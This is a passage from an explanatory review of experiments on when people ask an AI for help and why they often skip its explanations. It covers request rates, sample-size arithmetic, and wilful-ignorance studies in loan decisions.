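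### How many participants?

Ten choices by one person contain less information than ten choices by ten people, because some people ask often and others hardly ever. The usual correction divides the number of observations by

1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of cases per person and r is how strongly one person's cases resemble each other, from 0 to 1. If everyone in the food study had had the same 30 per cent chance of asking on each statement, individual request rates would have had a standard deviation of about 14 points. The actual figure was 26, which implies an r of roughly 0.25. For estimating how often people ask, the study's 8,100 choices were therefore worth about 2,500 choices by different people. Scores on the food statements varied no more than chance would produce, so the loss of information about accuracy was much smaller.

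The sample also shrinks at each stage. With the study's average rates and the same 6 to 4 mix throughout, the numbers are:

| Stage | Expected number of statements |
|---|---|
| All statements | 8,100 |
| Participant asks for the verdict | 2,430 |
| Participant also opens the explanation | 1,863 |
| Participant opens the explanation of a wrong verdict | 745 |

Suppose researchers want to know whether explanations help people to resist wrong verdicts. Everyone who asks for a verdict gets it, and the researchers randomly assign whether it comes with an explanation. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 23 to 33 per cent, at the 5 per cent significance level, they need about 312 answers given after a wrong verdict with an explanation and 312 after a wrong verdict without one. If each participant sees an average of 1.2 wrong verdicts, that takes 520 participants.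 If only one verdict in ten is wrong, the average falls to 0.3 and the study needs 2,080 participants. These figures are minimums because they treat answers as independent.

Inferring the askers' gain from separate arms takes even more participants. The invented gain of 7.3 points becomes a difference of 2.2 points between the choice arm and the arm without AI, because 70 per cent of the answers in the choice arm involve no help. Detecting that difference takes about 6,900 answers per arm, or 1,380 participants in total with ten statements each. Withholding half of the requested verdicts at random would take about 1,400 requests, which 470 participants could supply. If the request rate were halved and the gain stayed the same, the separate arms would need roughly four times as many participants, while random withholding would need twice as many.

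The same loss of precision appears in real data. *Gaines and Kuklinski (2011) Estimators for Hybrid Experiments*, the documentation for a software package, applies Gaines and Kuklinski's method to Republicans' ratings of Barack Obama. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty of an estimate, was 5.1 for the average effect of the treatment and 13.1 for its effect on people who would choose it. An experiment with enough participants to measure the average effect of an AI's help may therefore have far too few to measure its effect on the people who would ask for it.

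## When do people ask an AI for help?

Participants in the food study asked for the AI's verdict on 30 per cent of statements, while people answering questions about films in a 2026 study asked for it about 90 per cent of the time. The studies differ in almost every respect, so the gap doesn't measure how keen each group was on AI. Experiments that change one feature at a time are a better guide to what makes people ask.

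### When asking takes effort

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* includes a forecasting game that 69 people played for a university course assignment. They acted as city managers and forecast quantities such as the number of applications for a grant. In ten of the rounds, participants made a first forecast, saw a recommendation from the city's AI system, and could then see another from a "personal AI" if they typed a code correctly before time ran out.

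Most experiments record only whether a participant saw the AI's output. This one also recorded whether she tried to.

| Code length | Time limit | Tried to see the advice | Saw it | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 characters | 10 seconds | 54% | 51% | 95% |
| 6 characters | 10 seconds | 49% | 43% | 88% |
| 8 characters | 10 seconds | 46% | 40% | 87% |
| 10 characters | 10 seconds | 43% | 30% | 69% |
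| 10 characters | 8 seconds | 42% | 20% | 47% |

The share of rounds in which people saw the advice was 31 percentage points lower with the hardest code than with the easiest, but the share in which they tried to see it was only 12 points lower. Most of the drop came from people who tried to see the advice and failed. Attempts are also an imperfect measure of how many people wanted the advice, because someone who expects to run out of time has little reason to start typing.

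All participants got the codes in the same order, from short to long, and each length came with different forecasting tasks. Participants may have tried less often because the codes were longer, they were getting bored, or the later tasks seemed easier. They also learned the true outcome after each round, which could have changed their opinion of the AI. Assigning the code lengths at random would have separated the effect of effort from these other causes.

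People also differed widely in how often they saw the advice. In the two rounds with four-character codes, the average was 51 per cent, but most participants behaved the same way both times. Of the 69 participants, 28 never saw the advice, 12 saw it once and 29 saw it twice. If everyone had had the same chance of seeing it in each round, about 17 would never have seen it, 34 would have seen it once and 18 twice.

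People also used advice that they would not always have worked to obtain. In earlier rounds, both recommendations appeared automatically, and in their final forecasts participants gave about 28 per cent of the weight to the personal AI, 37 per cent to the city's system and 35 per cent to their own first forecast. When they had to enter a four-character code to see the personal AI's advice, they didn't try in 46 per cent of rounds. The tasks were different, but the results suggest that how much people use advice already on the screen doesn't show how much they want it.

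### When money is at stake

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether people ask for help more or less often when mistakes cost them money. Its five experiments had 3,132 participants in total and used the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could type an answer, write "I don't know" or leave the box blank. The researchers call the last two options suspending judgement. They randomly decided who had access to an AI.

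The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text, so that the AI would get them wrong. In the first experiment, participants could put the questions to Step 3.5 Flash, a language model from StepFun. In the other four, participants saw one of three stored replies from the same model. The researchers describe these replies as incorrect, although one gives the colour of a cartoon turtle as green, which their answer key accepts.

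In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for suspending judgement. Participants chose whether to ask the AI in two of these experiments, while in the third its reply appeared automatically.

| Experiment | Money at stake | Questions asked about, out of six | Suspended judgement: without AI / with AI | Correct: without AI / with AI |
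|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI on request, payment rule explained once | No | 5.44 | 17% / 1% | 28% / 10% |
| | Yes | 4.93 | 21% / 2% | 33% / 17% |
| AI on request, reminder with every question | No | 5.27 | 32% / 2% | 28% / 11% |
| | Yes | 4.53 | 41% / 8% | 27% / 16% |
| AI reply shown automatically, reminder with every question | No | – | 35% / 1% | 27% / 7% |
| | Yes | – | 39% / 7% | 27% / 14% |

Money made people ask less often, although they still asked about most of the questions. In the earlier value-of-information example, higher stakes made asking more worthwhile. One possible reason for the opposite result is that the payment rule rewarded caution. If p is the probability that an answer is right, then:

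expected payment in cents = 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

Answering therefore pays only when the answer is more likely to be right than wrong, and someone who plans to write "I don't know" has no need to ask the AI. But this explains only part of the result. In the experiment where the rule was explained once, people with access to the AI wrote "I don't know" hardly more often when money was at stake, so they must have answered for themselves most of the questions they would otherwise have asked the AI about. They may have thought harder, or searched the web, which the researchers did not record.

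Participants also became less willing to follow the advice they saw. When the reply appeared automatically, money still raised accuracy from 7 to 14 per cent, so asking less often can't explain that improvement.

Access to the AI had a much larger effect than money. In the first two experiments, which involved no bonuses or penalties, access to the AI reduced suspended judgement from 36 to 6 per cent and from 44 to 3 per cent. In one experiment, it also raised average confidence, measured on a scale from 0 to 100, from 29.6 to 75.9 without money at stake and from 37.7 to 73.5 with money at stake. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that access to the AI would weaken the effect of money on suspended judgement, but they found no significant evidence of this.

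Based on the averages for the experiment with requests and reminders, people with the AI would have lost about 36 cents each over the six questions under the payment rule, compared with 3 cents for people without it. Both groups would have done better by writing "I don't know" every time.

The researchers chose questions that this model would get wrong, so the loss of accuracy doesn't show how AI advice affects accuracy in general. They also tested the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which were often right on every question except the hardest. With a better model, the same habit of asking the AI and copying its answer could have raised accuracy.

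Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall in suspended judgement can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But a participant who hasn't seen a film and expects an AI to know the answer may reasonably type its reply instead of "I don't know". The experiments do show that most people didn't discover how unreliable the advice was in time to protect themselves. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't tested whether people would suspend judgement as rarely with an AI that is usually right.

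### Asking for advice or handing over the task

People may be happy to ask an AI for advice but not to let it act for them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, 121 people read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday party or prepare for a work presentation. Three AI advisors responded to each dilemma. The researchers used a questionnaire about each participant's values to design the advice. One advisor recommended the option those values favoured and gave reasons based on them. Another recommended the same option for other reasons, and the third used the participant's values to argue for the opposite option.

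Participants had to choose one of three advisors. In 40 per cent of cases, they chose the one that shared their values but recommended the opposite option, compared with 31 per cent for the one that matched both their values and their decision, and 29 per cent for the one that matched only their decision. This suggests that people don't always ask for advice to hear their own view confirmed. But the result doesn't show whether they wanted advice at all, because they had to choose an advisor.

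In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, participants could decline all three advisors for a set of new tasks. They declined all three in 12 per cent of choices about whom to consult, 27 per cent of choices about who should draft a message, and 38 per cent of choices about who should act for them. The questions about consulting and acting used the same six situations, including screening job candidates and responding to an apology, so the 26-point difference is good evidence that people are more reluctant to hand over a task than to ask for advice about it. The drafting figure is harder to compare because that question used different situations.

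All of these choices were hypothetical, and participants made them without seeing the advisors' advice on the new tasks. Choosing an advisor took no more effort than declining one. In practice, people have to write a question and read the reply, so the 88 per cent who chose an advisor here probably overstates how often people would consult an AI.

### Does making people ask reduce overreliance?

Some researchers have made AI help optional, hoping that people will think more carefully about it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, took the idea from medicine, where a "cognitive forcing function" is a step that makes doctors stop and think while deciding, such as a checklist or a pause before a diagnosis. They cite evidence that people can resist advice they did not ask for when it contradicts their first idea.

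Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals. For each meal, they identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. Buçinca and colleagues tested three interventions:

- On demand: participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation only if they clicked a button.
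- Update: participants answered first, then saw the suggestion and explanation and could change their answer.
- Wait: the suggestion and explanation appeared after 30 seconds.

Other participants either saw the suggestion and explanation straight away or had no AI. When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion straight away agreed with it 64 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent across the three interventions. The interventions raised the share who identified the right ingredient in these cases from 8 to 27 per cent, still below the 49 per cent among people without AI.

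The benefit was smaller for the full decision, which also included choosing the replacement. Overreliance fell from 30 to 26 per cent, but the drop was not significant, and accuracy across all the meals did not improve. People also rated the interventions as more complex than seeing the suggestion straight away.

These results are only limited evidence for on-demand help. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three interventions, and the 48 per cent figure combines all three. They also don't report how often people clicked the button. If participants rarely clicked, they would have agreed with fewer wrong suggestions because they saw fewer, even if they thought no harder about those they saw. They would also have missed right suggestions, as people did in Kokje and colleagues' face-matching experiment.

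In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, making people ask for advice did little to protect them from error. With no money at stake, participants were right 11 per cent of the time when they had to ask and 7 per cent when the reply appeared automatically. With money at stake, the figures were 16 and 14 per cent. These comparisons are between separate experiments, but one would expect a small difference when people ask about most questions anyway.

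Cau and Spano, at the University of Cagliari, tested whether the kind of on-demand explanation matters, using data about job applicants. The four kinds were:

- reasons for the AI's verdict on the particular case
- statistics about the data used to train the AI
- reasons for the verdict, with information about how the AI works across cases
- a combination of reasons and statistics about the training data

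Accuracy and overreliance did not differ significantly among the four explanations. All four were available on request, so this comparison doesn't test whether making people ask is better than showing them everything, and it neither confirms nor contradicts the 2021 result. It suggests that changing what an optional explanation contains may not be enough to improve decisions.

### Which people ask?

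Need for cognition is a personality trait that describes how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites research from fields such as advertising and health communication in which people high in this trait look for more information and process it more deeply. They might therefore ask an AI more often, or they might prefer to work out the answer themselves.

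In Cau and Spano's study, more curious participants asked for help less often and were more confident. People high in need for cognition, a related trait, were also more confident. Confidence could explain why the curious participants asked less, but the study does not establish that it did.

In the food study, people who tend to leave decisions to others asked for help slightly more often. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* found a clearer pattern. People with strong values, meaning those who put one of the competing values well above the other, declined all the advisors more often. The third of participants with the strongest values did so in 17 per cent of choices about consulting and 41 per cent of choices about drafting, compared with 5 and 16 per cent for the third with the weakest. Strong values may make a decision easier, so that people need less advice, or they may make people less willing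 to let an AI influence it.

How much people gain from optional help can also depend on their need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues concluded that their interventions mainly benefited people high in this trait. When the AI was wrong, those people got the full decision right 2 per cent of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately and 11 per cent of the time with an intervention. Among people low in the trait, the figures were 3 and 6 per cent, which was not a significant difference.

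The gap between the two groups is less convincing for the simpler task of identifying the ingredient. Accuracy rose from 8 to 29 per cent among people high in need for cognition and from 9 to 26 per cent among people low in it, and both increases were significant. Buçinca and colleagues tested the groups separately, so a significant result in only one group doesn't establish that an intervention works better for that group.

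Later results are also mixed. Cau and Spano found that with on-demand explanations, accuracy and overreliance did not differ significantly between people low and high in need for cognition. Their study of loan decisions, *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, did not test on-demand help but also found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. In another study, Cau and Spano (2025) found that when the AI was wrong and had low confidence, explanations of individual verdicts reduced overreliance among people low in need for cognition and increased it among people high in it. Together, these results make it hard to predict from need for cognition alone who will benefit from an explanation.

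### Can request rates be compared?

The experiments recorded very different request rates, but they also measured different things.

| Task | What people could ask for | What asking involved | How often they asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food statements | A verdict | One click | 30% |
| Face matching | A verdict | One key press | 26.5% |
| Film questions | An AI's answer | One request per question | 88–91% without money at stake, 76–82% with it |
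| City forecasts | A second AI's recommendation | A four-character code | 54% tried, 51% succeeded |
| Everyday situations | An advisor to consult | A hypothetical choice | 88% |

Difficulty probably explains much of the gap between the food and film studies. People without AI were right on about 28 per cent of the film questions, while participants in the food study were right on 73 per cent of the statements they answered alone. Someone guessing whether a statement is a fact or a myth has an even chance of being right, but it's harder to guess what vehicle a character drives.

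Whether asking the AI saves effort also depends on how hard it is to answer alone. In the food study, participants could click "myth" and move on, so asking for the verdict added a step. In the film study, they had to think of an answer and type it, so copying the AI's reply may have been the easiest way to finish.

The food study's volunteers wanted to know their own score, while Marcoccia and colleagues recruited paid participants, who had more reason to finish quickly. In the forecasting game, participants saw one AI's recommendation before they could ask for another, so the request rate measured demand for a second opinion.

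These differences don't affect comparisons within the film experiments. Those comparisons are good evidence that this payment rule reduced requests, by about 8 percentage points in one experiment and 12 in the other. A bonus without a penalty, or an AI that people had found to be reliable, could increase requests instead.

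## Why do people take the verdict and skip the explanation?

In the food study, participants asked for the verdict on only 30 per cent of statements, but when they did, they opened the explanation about three-quarters of the time. Alex Chan, an economist at Harvard Business School, found almost the reverse among people using an AI to decide on loans. *Explanations on Mute*, from the school's AI Institute, reports that about 80 per cent chose to see the AI's verdict but only about 45 per cent the explanation.

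*Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), a working paper on two experiments, gives two reasons. People may avoid an explanation because it could show that a profitable decision is unfair, and they may not realise when one would help them decide.

### Two borrowers and one recommendation

In the main experiment described in *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026), 2,512 participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender. They considered real requests for $10,000 from unemployed people who needed money for living expenses, and saw each borrower's income, race, gender and family size. The AI's verdict was that one borrower had less than a 10 per cent chance of defaulting and the other more than 90 per cent. Participants could follow the AI and approve only the low-risk borrower, or override it and approve both.

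The decisions could affect real borrowers, because the experiment could randomly select a participant's response, and that response alone would determine what the lender did. Chan's preregistered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), excluded from the analysis anyone who misunderstood this.

Some participants received a fixed bonus of 50 cents whatever they decided, while others received a dollar if the loan was repaid, according to Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the working paper. The second group therefore had a financial reason to follow the AI.

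The registered plan also varied what participants could see:

| What varied | Versions |
|---|---|
| The AI's verdict | Shown automatically, or on request |
| The explanation | Always shown, never shown, or on request |
| Hint about an optional explanation | None; financial factors might have mattered; demographics might have mattered |
| Difference between the borrowers' profiles | Race and gender, or an odd or even phone number |
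| Content of the explanation | A vague description of the AI; that plus the effect of financial factors; that plus the effects of financial factors, race and gender |

Chan planned to let about a quarter of the participants choose whether to see the verdict. If he did so, the 80 per cent figure comes from roughly 600 people.

The more detailed explanations used SHAP, a method that divides an AI's prediction among the facts behind it. SHAP adds the facts in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the prediction. Suppose an AI predicts a default risk of 50 per cent given no facts about a borrower, 70 per cent given only her income, 60 per cent given only her gender, and 90 per cent given both. Income adds 20 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so SHAP assigns it the average, 25. Gender adds 10 or 20 points, so SHAP assigns it 15. Together they account for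 the 40-point rise. A participant who reads this explanation learns that the borrower's gender raised her predicted risk.

### What the repayment bonus changed

People on the repayment bonus were more likely to look at the verdict, and less likely to look at the explanation, than people on the fixed bonus. According to Altiorem, the repayment bonus made people 8.8 percentage points, or 19.5 per cent, more likely to skip the explanation. These figures imply that about 45 per cent of people on the fixed bonus skipped it (8.8 ÷ 0.195), compared with about 54 per cent on the repayment bonus. About half of all participants would then have opened the explanation. The Harvard Business School AI Institute gives a slightly lower figure, 45 per cent, but the two summaries may be describing different groups.

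If these figures are right, the repayment bonus explains only a small part of the skipping. About 54 of every 100 people on that bonus skipped the explanation, but about 45 would probably have skipped it on the fixed bonus too.

The gap between the bonus conditions depended on what the explanation might reveal. It was about 10 points in a version that emphasised checking the AI for fairness, and it almost disappeared when arbitrary details replaced the demographic information. Chan also reports that the effect faded when participants expected a purely financial explanation. So the bonus doesn't seem to have made people avoid explanations in general.

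But comparisons between versions are less precise than the overall result. If each version had 300 people on each bonus, a 10-point gap would have a margin of error of about 8 points. The difference between a 10-point gap in one version and no gap in another would have a margin of error of about 11 points.

Altiorem reports that explanations revealing an effect of race and gender made participants 7.4 percentage points, or 40.6 per cent, more likely to treat the borrowers equally. This implies a rise from about 18 to 26 per cent, so roughly three-quarters still followed the AI. The result held when Chan accounted for how accurate participants thought the AI was, which suggests that people overrode it because they thought it was unfair, not because they doubted its prediction.

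The contrast with the food study is partly due to who saw the explanation button. In the food study, only people who had asked for the verdict saw the button. In the loan experiment, most participants saw the verdict, either automatically or because a short profile gave them little other basis for predicting who would repay. Many of them may have had no particular interest in the AI's reasons. As a share of all cases, participants opened explanations about twice as often in the loan experiment (45 per cent) as in the food study (23 per cent).

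### Moral wiggle room

Chan interprets the effect of the repayment bonus as wilful ignorance, or avoiding information because it would make a selfish choice harder to justify. The best-known experiment on this behaviour doesn't involve AI. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) asked people to choose how much money they and a stranger would receive. In the basic version, people could take $6 and leave the stranger $1, or take $5 and leave the stranger $5, and 74 per cent chose the equal split.

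In another version, a coin toss decided between two sets of payments:

| Choice | Chooser receives | Stranger receives if their interests conflict | Stranger receives if their interests align |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

The chooser knew her own payments but not the stranger's, which she could reveal by clicking a button. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports that 44 per cent of people didn't click. When the interests conflicted, only 37 per cent chose the fair option, half the share in the basic version. Nobody who hadn't clicked in that situation chose it.

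Dana, Weber and Kuang call this moral wiggle room. A person who takes $6 without looking can tell herself that she may not have hurt anyone. They conclude that many people are fair mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others.

One alternative is that the people who didn't look were simply selfish and would have taken the $6 anyway. The numbers suggest otherwise. When the interests conflicted, about half of the people looked, and 75 per cent of those chose the fair option. If 74 per cent of everyone would have been fair with full information, then the share among those who didn't look must be about 73 per cent:

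(74 − 0.5 × 75) ÷ 0.5 = 73 per cent

This calculation uses the same reasoning as the choice-arm calculation for the food study, including the assumption that having a choice about looking doesn't change how people act on what they see. If that assumption holds, most of those who stayed ignorant would have given up the extra dollar if they had known what it cost the stranger.

Clicking a button also takes effort and delays the end of the experiment. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, instead gave participants two folders, one that revealed the stranger's payments and one that didn't. Opening either took the same effort and time. Even so, 53 per cent chose not to see the payments. When interests conflicted, 22 per cent chose the fair option, compared with 78 per cent when everyone saw the payments. Only 27 of the 54 students made the decisions,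 so these percentages are imprecise, but they make it unlikely that effort explains the original result.

Later studies show that the behaviour is common. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023), a meta-analysis covering 6,531 participants, found that on average 40 per cent avoided easily available information about how their actions affected others. When people could choose whether to see this information, altruistic behaviour was 15.6 percentage points lower than when everyone received it.

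Rates of wilful ignorance ranged from 16 to 73 per cent in the 14 studies that Grossman and Hua compared. In one study, far fewer people stayed ignorant when they decided whether to look and made their choice on separate screens, but another study found almost no difference. Staged disclosure also separates these steps, so the amount of wilful ignorance in a loan experiment may depend on how researchers arrange the screens.

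### Avoidance or indifference?

A repayment bonus could lead people to skip explanations even if they have no wish to protect their conscience. Suppose a participant has already decided to follow the AI because she wants the dollar. The explanation can't change her decision, so under the value-of-information model it has no value to her, and she skips it to save time. A participant on the fixed bonus can approve both borrowers without losing money, so learning that the AI penalised race or gender might change her decision.

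Indifference would produce the same pattern Chan found. People on the repayment bonus would skip more explanations about race and gender, and the gap would disappear when borrowers differed only in their phone numbers, because those shouldn't change anyone's decision. The phone-number version is therefore good evidence against a general dislike of explanations, but it doesn't show whether people skipped them because of a guilty conscience or a lack of interest.

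Comparing the group that always sees the explanation with the group that never does can help to distinguish avoidance from indifference. If people on the repayment bonus override the AI more often when they have to see that it penalised a borrower's race or gender, some of those who skip the explanation are avoiding something that would have changed their decision. If they follow the AI equally often either way, indifference is the simpler account. The 7.4-point rise in equal treatment suggests that the information matters to some people, but distinguishing the two accounts requires the figure for people on the repayment bonus alone.

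People may also stay ignorant because they dislike difficult choices or aren't paying attention. In *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026) tested these possibilities with a preregistered experiment. They argue that ignorant people's selfish choices don't prove selfish motives. In the game with the stranger, someone who hasn't looked knows that A gives her an extra dollar and that the stranger is equally likely to do well or badly whichever option she picks, so even a generous person who forgot to click would sensibly choose A.

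Each participant therefore made decisions in three situations, with some of the payments hidden until they chose to reveal them:

| Situation | Possible reasons for staying ignorant | Stayed ignorant |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing money between herself and a charity | Excuse for selfishness, avoiding a difficult choice, inattention | 22.5% |
| Dividing money between two charities, with a trade-off between fairness and the total given | Avoiding a difficult choice, inattention | 20.4% |
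| Dividing money between two charities, with one option clearly better | Inattention | 13.5% |

People stayed ignorant almost as often when they had nothing to gain as when their own money was at stake, and the difference was not significant. When participants' own money was at stake, 41 per cent of the decisions to stay ignorant about a charity's payment came from people who ignored information only in that situation, as one would expect of someone looking for an excuse. Another 33 per cent came from people who ignored information in all three situations.

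Participants on Chan's fixed bonus were in a similar position to those dividing money between two charities. They had no money at stake, but they had to choose between helping both borrowers and protecting the lender from a likely default. Some of the 45 per cent who skipped the explanation may have done so to avoid making that choice harder, or because they weren't paying much attention. The same could be true of people on the repayment bonus, which is another reason not to attribute all of their skipping to moral wiggle room.

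### Does ignorance protect people from blame?

If people skip explanations to avoid looking bad, ignorance should make others judge them less harshly. Chan's registered plan included a test of this. Participants could reduce another person's bonus of up to $10, at a cost to themselves of one cent for each dollar they took away. They did this for three cases in which the other person had made a "selfish" loan decision:

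- the person knew that the AI took account of race
- the person did not know
- the person had the chance to find out and declined it

According to Altiorem's summary, when people on the repayment bonus had accepted biased recommendations, participants took away 13.3 per cent of those people's earnings. Penalties were 51 per cent higher for people who chose not to learn whether race and gender had affected the verdict. Altiorem doesn't name the comparison group, which is presumably the people who had no chance to find out.

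On that reading, observers treat chosen ignorance as worse than ordinary ignorance, so skipping the explanation offers little protection from others who know about it. People may still skip it to protect their self-image, or because they don't expect anyone to find out. In this design, a penalty of 13.3 per cent of a $10 bonus would cost little more than a cent to impose, so the results may overstate how much people would punish if punishing were expensive.

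Other findings are less consistent. Grossman and Hua cite one experiment in which ignorance reduced blame and others in which the possibility of punishment changed how often people stayed ignorant. Whether ignorance works as an excuse probably depends on whether observers can see that the person chose it.

### Putting a price on an explanation

Chan's other experiment removed the question of fairness. Participants predicted whether a past loan applicant had repaid, with a bonus for accuracy. The AI had labelled the applicant "high risk", and participants could bid for a one-line explanation naming the main factor behind the label. The registered plan, *Value of AI Explanations* (Chan, 2025), specified 1,000 participants in four groups of 250.

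Chan, like Srinivasan, had people name a payment to measure how much they wanted an explanation. To encourage honest bids, Chan used the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure. Each participant names the most she would pay, and the computer then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than her bid, she buys the explanation at that price. Otherwise she pays nothing and doesn't see it.

Suppose the explanation is worth 30 cents to a participant. If she bids 50 cents and the price is 40, she pays 10 cents more than the explanation is worth to her. If she bids 10 cents and the price is 20, she misses an explanation worth 30. Bidding 30 avoids both mistakes. Her bid determines only whether she buys, so bidding low doesn't reduce the price.

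In the planned experiment, half of the participants would see any explanation they bought before making their prediction, and the other half would see it only after their prediction was final. An explanation that arrives afterwards can't improve the prediction, so any money people offer for it must reflect curiosity or something similar. If bids are higher when the explanation comes first, the difference shows how much people expect it to help them.

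### The employment gap

The applicant had a two-year gap in employment. The AI had learned from data in which such gaps usually meant that someone had been dismissed. Participants bid once before and once after reading a private note, which said that the applicant had spent those two years on an accredited training programme and had not lost a job.

The note should make the explanation more useful. If the employment gap was the main reason for the "high risk" label, the participant now knows that the AI misread the gap. If the main reason was something else, such as debt, the note gives her no reason to doubt the label. She can find out which is true only by reading the explanation.

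Suppose, for example, that an applicant labelled high-risk has an 80 per cent chance of defaulting, whatever the reason for the label. A participant who has seen only the label should predict a default, and she will be right 80 per cent of the time. The explanation wouldn't change her prediction, so it has no value apart from satisfying her curiosity.

Now suppose the note lowers the chance of default to 30 per cent if the gap caused the label, and leaves it at 80 per cent otherwise. If the two causes are equally likely, the overall chance of default is 55 per cent:

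0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 80 = 55 per cent

Without the explanation, she should still predict a default, and will be right 55 per cent of the time. With it, she can predict repayment when the gap caused the label and default when it didn't. She will then be right 75 per cent of the time:

0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 80 = 75 per cent

If a right prediction earns a dollar, the explanation is now worth 20 cents. Its value is smaller when she already has a good idea of what caused the label:

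| Chance that the gap caused the label | Right without the explanation | Right with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75% | 79% | 4 points |
| 50% | 55% | 75% | 20 points |
| 90% | 65% | 71% | 6 points |

Working this out requires contingent reasoning, or considering what one would do in each possible case before knowing which is true. Participants didn't seem to do this without help. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, their bids fell by 25.6 per cent after the note. Bids rose by 23.7 per cent when participants received guidance that worked through both cases, one where the explanation names the gap and one where it names something else. A 40-cent bid would have fallen to about 30 cents without guidance and risen to about 49 cents with it.

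People may have skipped the explanation because they thought the note had already answered their question. Once they knew why the applicant had been out of work, more information about the loan could have seemed redundant, even though the note and the explanation are most useful together.

Everyone bid first without the note and then with it, so bidding a second time could have caused some of the fall. Participants who received guidance bid in the same order, but their bids rose, so repetition alone can't explain the difference between the groups. A more serious concern is that the guidance may have suggested that the researcher wanted higher bids. Researchers could test this with guidance about a case in which the explanation is useless, because participants who had understood the reasoning would not raise their bids.

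The timing of the explanation provides another check, because the note makes the explanation more valuable only if the explanation arrives before the prediction. If participants reason correctly, the note should raise bids for an early explanation relative to bids for a late one, even if curiosity fades in both groups.

This kind of mistake can't explain why people skipped explanations in the main loan experiment, where nobody had a private note. It may matter more at work, where a loan officer often knows something about an applicant that the AI doesn't. She could easily conclude that she needs the AI's reasons less because she knows the case well, even though that knowledge would let her spot a mistake in them.

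### Most people in Karlsruhe wanted the explanation

People usually wanted explanations in two experiments at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, which had 393 and 492 participants. In *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains*, Hüholt (2026) showed participants an AI's decision and let them choose whether to see the reasons. The decision concerned either a moral dilemma, like the choice of whether to divert a runaway trolley to save more lives, or a matching situation with no moral conflict.

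Average demand for explanations was high, although people expected reading one to cause more anxiety and discomfort in the moral dilemmas. People who were curious or wanted to form an accurate view asked for explanations more often. Those who wanted to protect their existing attitudes asked less often, especially when the AI's decision conflicted with their own judgement.

These results don't contradict Chan's, because participants in Karlsruhe were looking at a decision an AI had already made and had no profitable choice of their own to justify. People on Chan's repayment bonus, by contrast, could lose money if an explanation persuaded them to approve both borrowers. The Karlsruhe experiments suggest that a moral subject alone isn't enough to make most people avoid an explanation. They also show that people can avoid one to defend an opinion as well as to protect their income. But Hüholt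 measured these motives rather than assigning them, so other differences between people could explain why the motives were linked to demand for explanations.

Another part of Hüholt's dissertation suggests why the verdict itself can be attractive. In two experiments, 5,639 participants could make a donation decision themselves or delegate it. They delegated more often to an AI than to another person, and delegating made them feel less responsible. When the donation was real, they also adjusted their beliefs about the AI's abilities in a self-serving way. People who have persuaded themselves that the AI is competent have an excuse for accepting its verdict and may see little reason to examine its explanation.

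### Ordinary reasons for skipping

Many people may skip explanations because they are satisfied with the verdict. In interviews for *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to ordinary users, participants were less interested in the reasons when a prediction matched what they expected. One said that checking an explanation then would be a waste of time. Others still wanted an explanation, for example to justify a house price to a buyer or to learn how to lower their risk of diabetes.

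Kokje and colleagues' face-matching results fit this pattern, because people asked for the AI's similarity score more often when its verdict was wrong. But satisfied people skip the explanation when the AI agrees with them, while Hüholt's defensive participants skipped it mainly when the AI disagreed. These tendencies would partly cancel out in an average request rate, which could hide both.

Effort is harder to rule out as a reason for skipping the explanation in Chan's experiment than in Larson and Capra's. Looking at an explanation took extra time, and people in paid online studies often want to finish quickly. Effort should deter people on both bonuses, so it could account for much of the 45 per cent who skipped the explanation with nothing to gain. It can't easily account for the extra 8.8 percentage points among people on the repayment bonus, because the explanation took them no longer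 to read.

Grossman and Hua describe an experiment in which far fewer people stayed ignorant when the information appeared by default than when they had to click to see it. Many people may just take whatever requires no action, but the click was not much of an obstacle in itself, since people readily clicked when the information didn't threaten their excuse for a selfish choice.

Researchers could test these reasons separately by changing one feature of the loan experiment at a time:

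| Possible reason for skipping | Change to the experiment | Expected result if the reason matters |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | Shorten the explanation and say so on the button | Fewer people skip it on either bonus |
| Nothing to learn | Make the AI's predictions less certain, such as 40% and 60% risk | Fewer people skip it, even without demographic details |
| Satisfaction with the verdict | Ask which borrower seems riskier before showing the verdict | People skip it more when the AI agrees with them |
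| Excuse for a profitable choice | Increase the repayment bonus | More people skip it, but only if it might reveal unfairness |

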